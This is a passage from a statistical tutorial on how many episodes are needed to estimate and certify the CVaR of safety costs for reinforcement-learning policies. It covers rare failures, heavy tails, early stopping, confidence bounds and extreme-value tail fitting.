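$$n = \frac{V}{\alpha\, r^2\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^2}$$

episodes. With r = 5%, an ordinary 95% interval reaches about 10% to either side of the estimate. Halving r takes four times as many episodes.

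For exponential costs with mean 10, V is 100(2 − α) and the CVaR is 10(1 + ln(1/α)). The mean cancels in V/CVaR², so the result holds for exponential costs with any mean. For Pareto costs, the chance of a cost above x falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$, where a is the tail index and a lower index means a heavier tail. V/CVaR² is then 1/(a(a − 2)) + (1 − α)/a², which is 0.944 for a = 2.5 and α = 0.1. The table gives the number of episodes for r = 5%, with the tail count αn in brackets.

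| Quantity | Exponential costs | Pareto costs, index 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 400 | 320 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 700 (70) | 3,800 (380) |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 2,500 (25) | 38,300 (380) |
| CVaR, α = 0.001 | 12,800 (13) | 384,000 (380) |

The mean is slightly easier to estimate for the Pareto costs than for the exponential ones, but CVaR at α = 0.1 takes more than five times as many episodes. A precise estimate of the mean therefore doesn't imply a precise estimate of the tail. With 100 episodes, the number Tetteh and Fleming use, the relative standard error of the CVaR estimate at α = 0.1 is about 13% for exponential costs and 31% for these Pareto costs.

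### Why the tail count matters more than n

In the planning rule, n appears only in the product αn. The other factor, V/CVaR², describes the shape of the tail, which for Pareto costs is nearly the same at every level α. So 1,000 episodes at α = 0.01 give the same relative error as 100 episodes at α = 0.1, because both estimates average the ten worst episodes.

With exponential costs, the same relative precision takes fewer tail episodes as α falls, because the CVaR grows while the spread within the tail stays at 10 wherever the tail begins. This advantage disappears if the evaluator wants a fixed absolute precision. A standard error of one cost unit takes 1,900 episodes at α = 0.1, 19,900 at α = 0.01 and 199,900 at α = 0.001.

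Krishnamachari (2026) makes the same point in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* about the 99th percentile of computer response times: a run with too few requests gives an unstable percentile, no matter how many times one repeats the run. He also warns against counting correlated measurements as independent. One hundred episodes of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 step costs but only 100 values of C, ten of which are in the tail at α = 0.1.

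*READY or Not* (2026), a proposed procedure for approving AI agents for business use, requires evaluators to report the effective number of tail observations with the CVaR estimate. If that number is too small to give a useful upper limit, the outcome is "insufficient evidence", and evaluators are not allowed to relax the threshold instead.

### Failures rarer than the sample can show

Even the number of episodes in the tail is misleading if most of them have zero cost. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of its episodes, and each failure costs 1,000 while every other episode costs 0. The worst 10% of episodes then consists of the 1% that cost 1,000 and another 9% that cost 0, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

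With 100 episodes, the estimate is 100 times the number of failures, for up to ten failures. The chance of no failures is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%, and the estimate is then 0. Another 37% of evaluations have exactly one failure and give the correct value of 100, and the remaining 26% give 200 or more. When there are no failures, the standard error is also 0, so it gives the evaluator no warning.

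If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, 299 episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. For a small failure probability q, the number is roughly 3/q, so a policy that fails in one episode out of 1,000 needs about 3,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this calculation to certify failure rates of trained policies on a Safety-Gymnasium task, where about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

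Measuring the CVaR takes far more episodes than seeing one failure. When many costs tie, V is the variance of (C − VaR)⁺ over all episodes, divided by α. Here V is 99,000, so the planning rule gives 39,600 episodes for r = 5%. About 400 of them would be failures, and the number of failures determines the precision.

In this example the CVaR is exactly ten times the mean cost, which is also 10 here. This holds whenever nonzero costs are rarer than α. If P(C > 0) ≤ α, then at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes cost nothing, so the VaR is 0. The minimisation formula attains its minimum at the VaR, and setting z = 0 gives

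$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = 0 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(C-0)^+\big] = \frac{\mathrm{E}[C]}{\alpha} .$$

This is the upper end of the range between E[C] and E[C]/α. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) states the equivalent result for rewards, that if returns below the maximum are rarer than the tail level, the CVaR moves exactly with the mean.

The CVaR then adds no information beyond the mean. It ranks such policies in the same order and has the same relative standard error. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.02 only multiplies the CVaR by five.

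A limit on the CVaR is still stricter than the same limit on the mean. Under a CVaR budget of 25 at α = 0.1, a policy whose failures cost 1,000 and whose other episodes cost nothing may fail in at most 0.25% of episodes, which keeps its mean cost at or below 2.5. A policy exactly at that limit has a 78% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure. An evaluator needs about 1,200 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

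### Tails with infinite variance

Pareto costs have a finite CVaR if the tail index is above 1, but their variance is finite only if the index is above 2. As the index falls towards 2, the planning rule requires more episodes. At α = 0.1 and r = 5%, it requires 3,800 for an index of 2.5 and 19,900 for an index of 2.1. At an index of 2 or below, V is infinite and no number of episodes satisfies the rule.

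The estimate still converges to the true CVaR, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and its errors no longer follow a normal distribution. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, assume only that the average of $|C|^p$ is below a known limit, for some p between 1 and 2. They use an estimator that discards extremely large values, and their bound implies that the number of episodes needed for an error of at most ε is proportional to $(\alpha\varepsilon)^{-p/(p-1)}$. For p = 2 the exponent is the usual 2. For p = 1.5 it is 3, so halving the error takes eight times as many episodes instead of four. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, find the same rate when a learner must choose the option with the lowest CVaR, and prove that no method can improve on it in the worst case.

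The plain estimator also performs poorly in simulation. Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis (2010), in *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses*, plotted it for Pareto losses with indices of 1.5 and 1.33. With samples of up to 20,000, it remained erratic and tended to lie below the true value. Much of the CVaR comes from very large losses that most samples do not contain, and the estimate jumps when one appears. They propose replacing the largest observations with a fitted tail. Comparisons between two options are also unreliable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one option has the lower CVaR, but in some samples changing a single observation reverses the empirical ranking. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only polynomially with the sample size n.

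Limiting episodes to 1,000 steps, each costing at most one, keeps the variance of safety costs finite, at 250,000 or less, but the number of episodes needed can still be impractically large. For Pareto costs with index 1.5 and mean 10, then capped at 1,000, the planning rule at α = 0.1 gives about 12,900 episodes for r = 5%, about 18 times as many as for exponential costs. About 60% of V comes from episodes that cost more than 500, which occur about once in 1,800 episodes. About 95% of 100-episode samples contain no such episodes, so their standard errors are too small.

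### The best rate any estimator can achieve

*Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat, 2023) proves limits on how much a better estimator can help. A Markov cost process is an environment with the policy fixed, so that states follow one another at random and each has a cost. The evaluator observes the states and costs, can restart the process at will, and wants to estimate the CVaR of the total discounted cost over an infinite horizon. The paper shows that to guarantee an error of at most ε, every estimation method needs a number of observed steps that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε². This is a minimax bound, which means it applies to the best method on the process that is hardest for it.

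There are two proofs, each using a different process. The first process has two states, A and B. State B has zero cost, and state A has either zero cost or a very large one. An evaluator whose sample never visits A cannot tell which, so any estimate must be badly wrong in one of the two cases. The cost of A must grow very large as ε shrinks, so this proof doesn't apply to tasks with a fixed maximum cost per step. The second process has a single state with normally distributed costs. Two versions of this process differ in CVaR by 2ε, and distinguishing them takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. This proof also applies to estimating the mean.

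For costs with a known maximum, a simple method provably comes close to the limit. It cuts every run off after T steps and computes the ordinary empirical CVaR from the truncated totals. The error consists of a sampling part, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and a truncation part, which shrinks exponentially in T. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed for an error of ε again grows as 1/ε². Better methods can still reduce the constant factor, which may help a great deal in practice, but halving the error will still take about four times as many steps.

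### Planning from a pilot run

The planning rule needs V and the CVaR, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. The usual solution is a pilot run.

1. Fix α, the target r and the largest affordable number of episodes before looking at any results. Decide also how rare a failure the evaluation should be able to detect.
2. Run a pilot and compute the sample VaR and CVaR. Take the variance of (C − VaR)⁺ over all pilot episodes and divide it by α to get V.
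3. Calculate n from the planning rule. If 3/q is larger for the rarest failure of interest, use that number instead.
4. Run the episodes with new evaluation seeds and recompute the relative standard error. If it is above the target, extend the run or report the precision that was reached.

The 25 episodes from the worked example in the opening section can serve as a pilot. Their CVaR is 80 and the variance of the excess is 246.7, so V is 2,467 and the rule gives about 1,540 episodes for r = 5%. But this number depends heavily on the single worst episode. If that episode had cost 70 instead of 118, the rule would have given about 550, and if it had cost 218, about 3,400. Only two of the pilot's episodes are above the VaR, so the pilot can show that 25 episodes are too few, but it can't reliably show how many are needed.

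Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, found no universal criterion for choosing the size of a pilot sample. Their simulations estimate means, but the results carry over fairly well because the CVaR estimate is approximately an average of excesses. These excesses are very skewed because most are zero. For exponential costs at α = 0.1, their skewness is about 6.5, close to the 6.2 of a lognormal distribution that Wu and Kawai tested. They sampled until a nominal 95% confidence interval reached 10% to either side of the mean. For this lognormal, the result was within 10% of the truth in 93.3% of trials with a pilot of 20 samples and in 95.6% with a pilot of 500. For a much more skewed lognormal, the figure stayed near 84% even with a pilot of 1,000. A large pilot therefore helps when the tail is moderately heavy but does little when it is extreme. As a precaution,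 they describe multiplying the estimated variance by a factor above 1.

A pilot without failures is more dangerous than a noisy one, because its estimated variance is zero and the rule therefore requires no further episodes. Wu and Kawai show this for an event with a probability of 1%. A pilot of 30 trials contains no such event 74% of the time, and the procedure then stops immediately with an interval of zero width. The 3/q minimum in step 3 prevents this.

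One can either calculate n once or check the precision repeatedly as episodes are added. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Confidence Interval for the Gini Index* (2026) compares the two approaches in simulations of an inequality measure. Designs that calculated the sample size once, from a small pilot, often ended with an interval wider than intended. Checking after each addition avoids this because sampling continues until the interval is narrow enough, but it tends to stop when the sample happens to underestimate the variance. For a CVaR, such a sample usually lacks very high-cost episodes, so the estimate is also too low. In the 25-episode example, replacing the 118 with 70 reduces the estimate from 80 to about 61 and its standard error from 31 to 14.

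If the variance is finite, setting a minimum number of episodes limits the error caused by letting the data decide when to stop. *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (Blanchet, Glynn and Yang, 2026) shows that with infinite variance, the stopping point stays unpredictable even when the target interval is very narrow, and an interval that would be valid at a fixed n can lose its coverage. The cleanest design uses pilot episodes only to choose n and computes the final estimate from fresh episodes. This leaves the pilot episodes out of the estimate, but it makes n independent of the data used there.

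### Deciding whether the CVaR is within budget

Often the evaluator doesn't need the CVaR to within 5% and only wants to know whether it exceeds d. The relevant precision is then the distance between the CVaR and the budget. If the evaluator simply compares the estimate with d, the normal approximation gives the right verdict with 95% probability when

$$n = \frac{1.645^2\; V}{\alpha\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - d)^2} .$$

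For exponential costs with mean 10, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 33.03. About 80 episodes are enough to tell that this exceeds a budget of 25, compared with 700 to estimate the CVaR with r = 5%. A budget of 32 requires 4,900 episodes, and a budget of 33 requires 7.7 million. *CORE-RL* reports the same rapid growth for failure rates close to the certification threshold. If a policy's CVaR is exactly equal to its budget, no number of episodes is enough to decide whether the policy meets it.

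For the policy that fails in 1% of episodes, a sample of 299 episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A single failure already gives an estimate of 33, above the budget of 25, so 299 episodes correctly show that the policy is over budget 95% of the time. That is less than 1% of the 39,600 episodes needed for a precise estimate.

These numbers apply when wrongly approving a policy is as acceptable as wrongly rejecting one. An evaluator who approves a policy only if an upper confidence limit lies below the budget needs more episodes. The factor 1.645² = 2.7 becomes (1.645 + 0.84)² = 6.2 if a policy that is within budget is to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence.

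### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the evaluator of the exponential policy plans 100 episodes with a budget of 25, but checks the estimate after every 20 and stops as soon as the policy passes. The policy's true CVaR is 33, so it should fail. It would pass a single test of 100 episodes about 3% of the time. It passes the first check, which averages the two worst of 20 episodes, 28% of the time, and each later check gives it another chance to pass. An evaluator who stops early also always reports a CVaR of at most 25, however high the true value is.

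Stopping once the running estimate has settled is no better. Wu and Kawai tested such a rule on the mean of exponential data. It stopped after 129 samples on average, and its estimate was within the intended 10% only 74% of the time. One more sample changes an average of n values by an amount of order 1/n, whether or not the average is close to the truth.

Ordinary confidence intervals have their stated coverage only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that the chance of a false conclusion keeps growing if an analyst monitors such an interval continuously. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability, so it stays valid under repeated looks and any stopping rule, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. *Power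 comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) points to existing tests of this kind for VaR and expected shortfall.

Stopping early because the result looks *bad* is safer. If a policy can pass only after all n planned episodes, stopping early can't turn a fail into a pass, though it may reject some acceptable policies. *CORE-RL* recommends a version of this approach that starts with a small number of episodes and adds more only while certification still looks feasible.

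## What guarantee can be attached to the estimate?

An evaluator deciding whether to approve a policy needs a number that the true CVaR is unlikely to exceed. A 95% upper confidence limit is such a number, calculated from the episodes. If many evaluators each calculated a limit from fresh episodes of the same policy, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true CVaR. The simplest methods reach that rate only approximately, when n is large. Other methods guarantee it at every n, but they require an upper bound on the cost of an episode and usually many more episodes.

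### Normal and bootstrap intervals

The quickest interval to compute is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated by putting sample values into the variance formula. The 25 episodes from the opening section had an estimate of 80 and a standard error of about 31, which gives a 95% interval from 18 to 142. A one-sided 95% upper limit uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and is about 132.

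The percentile bootstrap avoids the variance formula. The evaluator resamples the observed costs several thousand times, as in the bias correction, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting CVaRs as the interval. For the 25 episodes, the upper end is 118, the highest observed cost, and no resample can have a higher CVaR. The tail count is 2.5, so a resample has a CVaR of 118 if it contains the worst episode at least three times. This happens in about 7.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% needed to put the 97.5th percentile at 118. The interval is also too low, because resampling repeats the downward bias of the original estimate.

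Both methods are unreliable when the sample contains too few failures. If a policy fails in 1% of its episodes at a cost of 1,000, as in the earlier example, 37% of 100-episode evaluations contain no failures. Every resample then consists of zeros, so both intervals shrink to the point 0 and exclude the true CVaR of 100. Both intervals contain the true value when there are one to five failures, so the actual coverage of these "95%" intervals is about 63%.

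The same problem occurs in a milder form when the cost distribution is smooth. The estimate and its standard error tend to be too small in the same samples, so the upper limit is most likely to be too low when the estimate is too low.

Simulations from finance show how far coverage falls in small samples. Baysal (2008), in *Empirical likelihood for value at risk and expected shortfall*, tested intervals from robust statistics, the bootstrap, and empirical likelihood, which reweights the observed losses and keeps every CVaR value that a plausible reweighting can produce. Coverage was close to nominal in large samples but noticeably lower with fewer than roughly 500 observations. Empirical likelihood did best at moderate sizes, though it too can only put weight on losses that are in the sample. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) simulates a market with time-varying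 volatility and heavy-tailed shocks. At α = 0.01 and 500 observations, which leaves about five in the tail, coverage was 15 to 20 percentage points below nominal.

### Why an upper limit needs a cap on cost

Without any assumption about costs, 100 zero-cost episodes can't guarantee a finite upper limit on CVaR. Suppose a rule gives a limit of 50 after such a result. A policy that costs 100,000 in one episode out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. But 99% of its 100-episode evaluations contain no failure, and in all of these the rule gives a limit that is too low. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it would still be too low for a policy whose rare failure costs enough.

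Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*) make this argument for both the mean and CVaR. It doesn't apply to VaR, which doesn't depend on how high the costs in the tail are. Their upper limit on VaR is one of the observed costs, chosen using the binomial distribution, and it holds for any cost distribution. At α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is the highest cost in a sample of 29 episodes, or the fifth-highest in a sample of 100.

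To guarantee a CVaR estimate, the evaluator needs outside knowledge about the tail. The simplest kind is a cap b that no episode's cost can exceed. Safety tasks often have one. For example, b = 1,000 if an episode has 1,000 steps that cost at most one each. If no natural cap exists, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping the cost function at a chosen value. The guarantee then applies only to the CVaR of the clipped cost, so a policy with much larger true costs could still pass.

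### Bounds for costs with a known cap

Brown (2007) derived the first such bounds. For costs between 0 and b, with a chance δ of being wrong, his upper limit is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha + b\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}} .$$

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) restates the theorem with its condition that the cost distribution be continuous. Counts of violations don't meet that condition, but adding a tiny random amount to each episode's cost would fix this without noticeably changing the CVaR.

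Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, need only the cap, for any δ up to 0.5. Their starting point is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of episodes costing at most x exceeds the true share by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every x simultaneously. So the evaluator lowers the empirical distribution function by ε everywhere and takes the CVaR of the result. Lowering the function amounts to removing the cheapest fraction ε of the episodes and putting them back at the cap. The worst α of this altered sample then consists of a share ε at cost b and the worst α − ε of the observed episodes. Pariente and Indelman write the limit in just this form:

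$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,b + \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} .$$

If ε is α or more, the altered tail lies entirely at the cap and the limit is b, which the evaluator knew already.

The first term can make up most of the limit. For exponential costs with mean 10 and a cap of 1,000, a typical sample of 10,000 episodes gives a limit of about 150 at α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, of which about 122 comes from the cap. The true CVaR is 33.0, and the normal approximation gives a limit of about 33.7.

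In experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper limit significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases, but they note that it can also be looser. The amount Brown's bound adds to the estimate depends only on b, α, δ and n. Theirs adds (ε/α)(b − m), where m is the average cost of the lowest-cost slice, of size ε, within the observed worst α. This amount is larger when the tail begins further below the cap. With a cap of 1,000, 10,000 episodes and α = δ = 0.05, Brown's bound adds 202. Theirs adds about 11 if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, but 245 if every sampled cost is zero, and safety costs are much closer to the all-zero case.

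The original paper wrongly stated that the upper limit doesn't depend on the cap. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) withdraws that statement and credits Vincent with finding the mistake. The limit does depend on the cap, but not on the lowest possible cost. A high cap therefore does harm even if costs rarely come near it, though a reader of the uncorrected text could conclude that it doesn't. The other correction fixes a reversed index in the definition of CVaR and leaves the theorems intact.

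According to the errata, Brown's upper limit adds an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whereas the newer one can grow like $1/\alpha$, which is worse for small $\alpha$. Brown's lower limit also has the $1/\alpha$ form. According to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020), Wang and Gao (2010) later improved the lower limit's dependence to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, but their method still requires costs bounded above and below.

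Lower confidence limits matter when the evaluator wants to prove that a policy is *over* budget. Thomas and Learned-Miller show that their lower limit is always tighter than Brown's. Their limit drops the share ε of the sample with the highest costs and extends the tail downwards by the same share, so it needs no cap on cost. Suppose 1,000 episodes of the 90/10 policy contain exactly 100 that cost 100. Then ε is 0.039 and the lower limit at α = 0.1 is 61, well above a budget of 25. Brown's formula with a cap of 1,000 gives −287.

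### What a perfect record can establish

Suppose every observed episode has zero cost, the cap is 1,000, α is 0.1, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence. The normal and bootstrap limits are then 0 at any sample size.

The limit of Thomas and Learned-Miller reduces to 1,000ε/α. At 100 episodes ε is 0.122, which is more than α, so the limit equals the cap. It falls below the cap only with 150 or more episodes. At 10,000 episodes it is 122, still almost five times a budget of 25, and it takes about 240,000 episodes to reach 25.

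A much simpler calculation does far better. Call any episode with a nonzero cost a failure, and let q be the probability of one. If q is at most α, the CVaR is the mean cost divided by α, and since no failure can cost more than 1,000, the CVaR is at most 1,000q/α. It remains to find an upper limit for q. A policy with failure probability q completes n episodes without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to δ gives the largest q that is still compatible with the record:

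$$\bar q = 1 - \delta^{1/n} .$$

After 100 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is 2.95%, so the upper limit on the CVaR is 295. The CVaR limit falls to 25 after about 1,200 such episodes and to 3.0 after 10,000.

No valid method can improve on these figures when every episode has zero cost. Suppose a method gave an upper limit of 200 on CVaR after 100 zero-cost episodes. A policy that fails in 2.5% of its episodes, at a cost of 1,000 each time, has a CVaR of 250 and an 8% chance of completing 100 episodes at zero cost. The method's limit would therefore be too low in at least 8% of evaluations of this policy, more than the 5% allowed. The same reasoning excludes any limit below 295. With a cap of 1,000 and no further assumptions, 100 zero-cost episodes aren't enough to certify that a policy meets a CVaR budget of 25.

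The gap between 1,200 and 240,000 episodes comes from the DKW inequality, which allows the same error ε at every point of the distribution. That error has to be large enough for the middle, where observed shares fluctuate most. If half of all episodes cost at most x, the observed share in 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.005. If 99.97% do, the standard deviation is only 0.00017. When none of the 10,000 episodes fails, the DKW bound still allows for a failure rate of 1.2%, equivalent to about 122 failures, while the binomial limit allows for the equivalent of three. If failures really were as common as the DKW bound allows, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in $10^{53}$.

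The binomial limit also works when some episodes fail. Vincent and colleagues give the general version, in which the limit is the largest q that gives a probability of at least δ of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. This is the one-sided form of the standard Clopper–Pearson interval, and no method can tighten it without adding artificial randomness. One failure in 100 episodes raises the limit on q to 4.7% and the limit on the CVaR to 466. With one failure, lowering the CVaR limit to 25 takes about 1,900 episodes in total.

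Its weakness is that it prices every failure at the cap. If a policy incurs a cost of 2 in a third of its episodes, the calculation returns 1,000. The minimisation formula offers a partial remedy. For any threshold t that the evaluator fixes before the test,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \;\le\; t + \frac{b-t}{\alpha}\,P(C>t) ,$$

because a cost above t can exceed it by at most b − t. The evaluator then needs a binomial limit only for episodes that cost more than t. With t = 10, about 2,000 episodes without a cost above 10 are enough to certify a CVaR of at most 25, however often the policy incurs smaller costs.

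### Bounds that are tight in the tail

The binomial method uses only whether each cost is above or below one threshold. Two other approaches use the whole sample and still avoid most of the loss from the DKW inequality.

Mhammedi and colleagues rewrite the CVaR as an ordinary mean. They multiply each episode's cost by 1/α if the episode belongs to the true worst fraction α and by 0 if it doesn't. (Episodes tied at the VaR get a weight in between.) The products have the CVaR as their mean and lie between 0 and b/α, so their variance is at most the mean times the maximum, CVaR · b/α. The average of n products therefore has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{CVaR}\cdot b/(\alpha n)}$. The corresponding expression in Brown's bound is $b/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, which is much larger if the CVaR is far below the cap b.

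The evaluator doesn't know which episodes belong to the true tail, and the proof has to account for that. The final result, for costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and with confidence 1 − 2δ, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \;\le\; \max\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{12\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ln\frac1\delta}{5\,\alpha n}},\; \frac{3\ln\frac1\delta}{\alpha n}\right) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{2\alpha n}} + \frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{3\alpha n}\right).$$

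The true CVaR appears on both sides, so its upper bound is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. For a perfect record, the second entry in the maximum is the larger one, and it shrinks like 1/n instead of $1/\sqrt n$. With a cap of 1,000, the bound is about 12 after 10,000 episodes and 25 after about 5,000.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) also lowers the distribution function, but by an amount that varies along the distribution. The method was designed for the losses of predictive models and applies equally to episode costs. Suppose the n costs are sorted from smallest to largest. If the cost distribution is continuous, then whatever its shape, the true share of episodes that cost no more than the i-th one follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. This beta distribution is narrow when i is near 1 or n and wide when i is in the middle.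 The procedure, based on a test statistic of Berk and Jones (1979), has four steps.

1. For each i, find the level that the true share falls below with some small probability s.
2. Choose s so that all n levels hold at once with probability 1 − δ. Software can do this numerically.
3. Build a distribution function that rises to these levels at the observed costs, and put the remaining probability at the cap.
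4. Take the CVaR of that distribution. It is a valid upper limit for discrete costs too.

For a perfect record, only the level for the largest cost matters, and the limit is $1{,}000(1-s^{1/n})/\alpha$, which is the binomial limit with s in place of δ. The probability that at least one of n levels fails is between s and ns, so s lies between δ/n and δ. The limit is then between 295 and 732 at 100 episodes, and between 3 and 12 at 10,000. Even if s is as low as δ/n, the limit falls to 25 by about 4,600 episodes. Snell and colleagues also propose a truncated version that drops the levels for low costs, which don't affect the tail. Fewer levels then have to hold at once, so each can be tighter.

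| Method | Limit after 100 zero-cost episodes | Limit after 10,000 | Episodes needed for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 1,000 | 143 | 330,000 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1,000 | 122 | 240,000 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 1,000 | 12 | 5,000 |
| Snell and colleagues, untruncated | 295 to 732 | 3 to 12 | 1,200 to 4,600 |
| Exact binomial | 295 | 3 | 1,200 |

The methods rank similarly on real data. Snell and colleagues used a model that detects objects in photographs, with a loss between 0 and 1, and set its detection threshold to minimise the CVaR limit. A band of constant width, like that of Thomas and Learned-Miller, gave an average limit of 0.971. The Berk–Jones band gave 0.453 and the truncated version 0.419. The CVaR on test data was between 0.21 and 0.23, so the best limit was still about twice the true value, while the constant-width limit was barely below the maximum possible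 loss.

Of these, the truncated band is the most useful general choice for an evaluator with a few hundred or a few thousand episodes, because it uses the size of each cost and doesn't require a threshold in advance. If nearly all costs are zero, the binomial limit is simpler and at least as tight.

### Costs without a cap

An assumption about how fast the tail falls can replace the cap. A cost is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant σ, its tail falls at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It is sub-exponential, or light-tailed, if its tail falls at least as fast as that of an exponential distribution.

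Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, gave the first bounds for these two classes. Their result limits the probability that the estimate is too *high* by more than a chosen amount, so it could support a lower confidence limit but not an upper one. Prashanth and colleagues then bounded errors in both directions, for light tails as well as heavy ones. For light-tailed costs with VaR v, the probability of an error larger than a small x is at most

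$$6\exp\!\left(-\,\frac{c\,n\,\alpha^2 x^2}{2(\sigma^2+v^2)}\right) .$$

The constant c depends on the unknown distribution, partly through its density near the VaR. The formula therefore describes how quickly errors become rare as n grows, but an evaluator can't calculate a limit from it.

Mhammedi and colleagues obtain bounds with explicit constants. In the sub-Gaussian case, the main term is proportional to $\sigma/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. Like the cap, σ has to come from outside the sample, because a sample without failures contains no information about how high the cost of a failure would be. Any cost between 0 and 1,000 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 500, and with that value the main term alone is well over 100 at 10,000 episodes and α = 0.1. The light-tail bounds are therefore most useful where physical or engineering knowledge justifies a much smaller σ. For tasks with a natural cap, the bounds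 in the table are better.

### From a limit to a decision

Vincent and colleagues turn any of these limits into a test by accepting a policy only if its upper limit is within budget. A policy that is over budget then passes with probability at most δ. The guarantee requires independent episodes and applies to the distribution that produced them, so for simulated episodes it holds for the simulator.

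They tested their limits on simulated robots with random starting states, computing each limit 1,000 times from fresh sets of 100 episodes. The CVaR limit was the DKW limit in a different form, with α = 0.3 and a permitted error rate of 20%. All the limits held at least as often as guaranteed. Only the limits for VaR and the failure probability were ever too low, so the CVaR limit was far more cautious than its 20% error rate required.

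The guarantee fails if the evaluator tests many policies and reports only the one with the lowest limit, because that policy is the most likely to have had a lucky sample. Vincent and colleagues and Snell and colleagues both correct for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the clean record needed to certify a CVaR of 25 rises from about 1,200 episodes to about 2,400 for each policy. An evaluator who instead chooses the policy from one set of episodes and calculates its limit from a new set can keep δ at 0.05.

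## Can a fitted tail stand in for episodes that were never seen?

The guarantees in the previous section hold for every distribution of costs below a cap, so they have to allow for unseen episodes at the maximum cost. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, assumes that high costs become rarer in a regular pattern as they increase. An evaluator who accepts this assumption can fit a curve to the moderately high costs in a sample and extend it to costs that no episode reached.

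### The peaks-over-threshold method

1. Choose a threshold u below the VaR.
2. Take the episodes that cost more than u and subtract u from each cost. The results are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the excesses.
4. Calculate the VaR and the CVaR from the fitted distribution.

Under a GPD, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

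or $e^{-y/\beta}$ in the limiting case ξ = 0. The scale β is in units of cost and stretches or shrinks the whole tail. The shape ξ determines how fast the tail falls. At ξ = 0 the excesses are exponential. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail like that of the Pareto costs in earlier sections, with a tail index of 1/ξ. With a negative ξ the tail ends at a finite cost, β/|ξ| above the threshold.

The reason for using this family is a theorem by Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975). For nearly all continuous distributions in common use, the distribution of the excesses comes arbitrarily close to a GPD as the threshold rises towards the highest possible cost. (The formal condition is that the maximum of n costs, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as n grows.) A limit of this kind must keep its form when the threshold rises further, and the GPD does. If the excesses over u follow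 a GPD, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of β + ξ(v − u).

A GPD has mean β/(1 − ξ). Applied to the excesses over the VaR, this gives the formula that Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, use:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\beta + \xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1-\xi} .$$

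The VaR comes from the same fit. If p is the share of episodes that cost more than u, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

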